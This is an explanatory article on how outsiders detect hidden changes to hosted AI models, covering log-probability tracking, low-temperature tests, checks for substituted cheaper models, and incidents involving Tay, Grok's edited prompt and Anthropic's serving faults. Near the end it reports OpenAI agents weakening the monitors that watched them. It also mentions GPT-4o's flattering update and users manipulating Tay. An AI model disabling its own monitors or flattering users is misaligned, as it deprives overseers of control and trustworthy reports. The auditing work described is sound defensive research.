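They flagged a change only if S was above 1 and far outside the service's usual variation. An S of 1 means that a typical token's probability had risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7. In laboratory tests the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, so this threshold for live services was cautious.

Over more than four months, the researchers monitored 189 endpoints (one company's service for one model) and flagged 37 changes on 29 of them. They flagged none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints and one on xAI's 14, while 34 of the 37 changes affected open models. A developer might reasonably expect open models to be the most stable, because anyone can download the original weights.

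The method can't distinguish new weights from new serving software. One flagged change was probably superficial, since only the text attached to the probabilities had changed. The researchers asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it made changes regularly.

Only 23 per cent of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many hosting companies, returned log probabilities. A second method needs only text. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts to which the model has two equally likely first words. They set the temperature, which controls how much randomness the software allows, as low as possible. If two words have scores z₁ and z₂,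 the ratio of their probabilities at temperature T is:

p₁ / p₂ = e^((z₁ − z₂)/T)

When two possible next words have equal scores, the model picks each half the time. Suppose a small change to the weights raises the first word's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the model picks the first word 1.01 times as often as the second, and nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it picks the first word e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as often, so a handful of requests is enough to reveal the change.

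The researchers tried this on small models they had deliberately altered. The test gave an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for the best rival text-only method at the same cost. They then monitored 53 live endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight.

One of the eight matched an entry in a public list of changes. Together AI, a hosting company, had begun sending requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to one with 14 billion. It had announced this, but a developer who didn't read the list might not have known that the old name now led to another model. The study's sample favoured cheap endpoints, so eight in 53 is not an estimate for the leading assistants.

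### Checking for a cheaper model

A hosting company can save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. Users can rarely detect this by asking the model to identify itself. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models could usually name their family but not their size, and that an instruction in the system prompt could make them give a false name. The researchers also trained classifiers to distinguish a model's replies from those of a copy compressed by rounding its weights, but the classifiers were right about 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. A dishonest company could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the advertised model.

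*API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for companies that replace only a fraction of the replies. The tester runs a trusted copy of the advertised model and measures how surprising each reply would be if that copy had written it:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

Honest companies use different temperatures and other settings, which tend to shift all the scores together. The test therefore finds the temperature that brings the average score closest to zero, then counts the replies that still score above 3. Too high a count suggests that another model wrote some of the replies.

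The researchers mixed replies from advertised and substitute models themselves, so they knew the right answer. With 200 requests, of which about 20 went to the substitute, the test detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. It wrongly flagged each of 26 endpoints with no substitution at most 6.9 per cent of the time. Many companies might be tempted to substitute a model's previous release for the new one, and the test completely missed one version of this, in which the older Qwen model was served from the developer's own platform. The test also requires the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on ChatGPT or Claude.

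The evidence of substitution is stronger for unofficial resellers, which offer access to well-known models at a discount or in countries where the makers don't sell it. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints from three of these services. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, which compares an endpoint's replies to certain questions with those of known models. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 per cent through the official API and about 37 per cent through the resellers. A fingerprint doesn't prove which model was running, but a gap this large is hard to explain by ordinary differences in settings. An app built on such a service could give poor medical answers even if Google's own model hadn't changed.

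### Tay: a chatbot meant to learn from strangers

Audits rarely reveal why a product changed, so the best-explained cases are incidents that a company had to account for publicly. On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a teenager, on Twitter. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes the bot's website: "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Users sent Tay racist and sexist messages, and it soon began posting its own. Microsoft shut it down after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets, and apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016).

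It is unclear how much Tay learned, though people often cite it as an AI that learned to be racist. Many of its worst tweets only repeated text that users had told it to repeat. Others were its own replies, including one that denied the Holocaust. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability. *Tay*, a BBC report by Lee, noted that the company did not explain what the vulnerability was.

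Microsoft's software may have changed Tay's weights by training the model on users' messages during those hours. Tay could also have produced the same kind of replies without any training, by drawing on a store of recent phrases. Either way, Microsoft had chosen to let the public influence the product, and users supplied the harmful material. Nothing suggests that Tay started its own training. A week later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online while testing it.

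### Grok: an edited prompt

xAI's explanation for Grok's remarks about South Africa in May 2025 was much more specific. According to the company's statement, which IT-Online quotes, the unauthorised edit directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI had blamed a similar edit for an earlier incident in February. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which an altered prompt reached Grok's users on X, two of which xAI attributed to employees and one to a faulty update. On xAI's account, people changed the prompt each time and the weights stayed the same.

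After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts. Engadget reported that the company also promised stricter checks on employees' edits and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Outsiders can compare successive versions of the published prompts, but they have to trust that xAI's servers use the published text. They also depend on xAI to explain which edit caused which behaviour. The Decoder noted that xAI did not at first clarify whether the edit behind the May incident had also led Grok to question the number of people killed in the Holocaust.

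### Claude: three faults in the serving software

In August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three overlapping faults.

The first fault began on 5 August and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8 per cent of requests, but a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic raised this to 16 per cent in the worst hour of 31 August. The system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server, so some people had repeated problems while others had none. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

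The second fault, which began on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a person who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the answer.

The third was an error in the software that selects each token from the model's probabilities. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and under certain conditions this method could discard the most likely one. If the software discards "cat" in the earlier "The dog chased" example and rescales the other probabilities, "ball" rises from 0.242 to 0.71. The model's weights and the probabilities it computed are unchanged, but "ball" is now the most likely token.

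Anthropic's engineers made the changes that caused or exposed these faults, but did not intend to affect quality. The company attributes all three faults to infrastructure and describes no change to the weights, although it does not say whether the servers for longer inputs ran the same checkpoint.

Anthropic took weeks to find the causes, even with full access to its systems. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The symptoms also differed between types of hardware, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company closed the incident on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault appeared. An outside tester would have been even less likely to discover the problem early. If 0.8 per cent of requests went to the wrong servers, a test with 500 questions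 would have had about four misrouted.

### Whether any product has rewritten its own weights

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of a consumer product whose model changed its own weights without approval. The 2025 update that made GPT-4o more flattering involved new weights, but OpenAI had trained and released them. These are a few prominent cases, not the result of a systematic search of incident databases or of companies' disclosures from 2026, so they don't rule out that such a change has happened.

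In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened the software that monitored them during internal coding jobs. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes changes to that software, not to the models' weights.

An incident enters a public record only if someone notices it, suspects the AI and reports it. Tay's tweets were public and shocking, but an assistant that became slightly worse at arithmetic might go unnoticed. If a hosted model did retrain itself, the change would look to outsiders like an ordinary update. Most of the 37 changes that log probability tracking flagged have no public explanation. Routine maintenance is by far the most likely explanation, especially since Nebius said it made changes regularly, but the measurements alone can't confirm it.

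A lack of reports is therefore more reassuring when outsiders would be likely to notice a change. As an invented example, suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a product has changed its own weights. If outsiders would discover and report such a change nine times out of ten, hearing nothing should lower that estimate to about 1 per cent. If they would do so only one time in ten, it should fall to about 9 per cent. Mac owners can inspect the model files and compare them with another Mac's, so a Mac is closer to the first case. A hosted assistant is closer to the second, because only the company can examine the weights.
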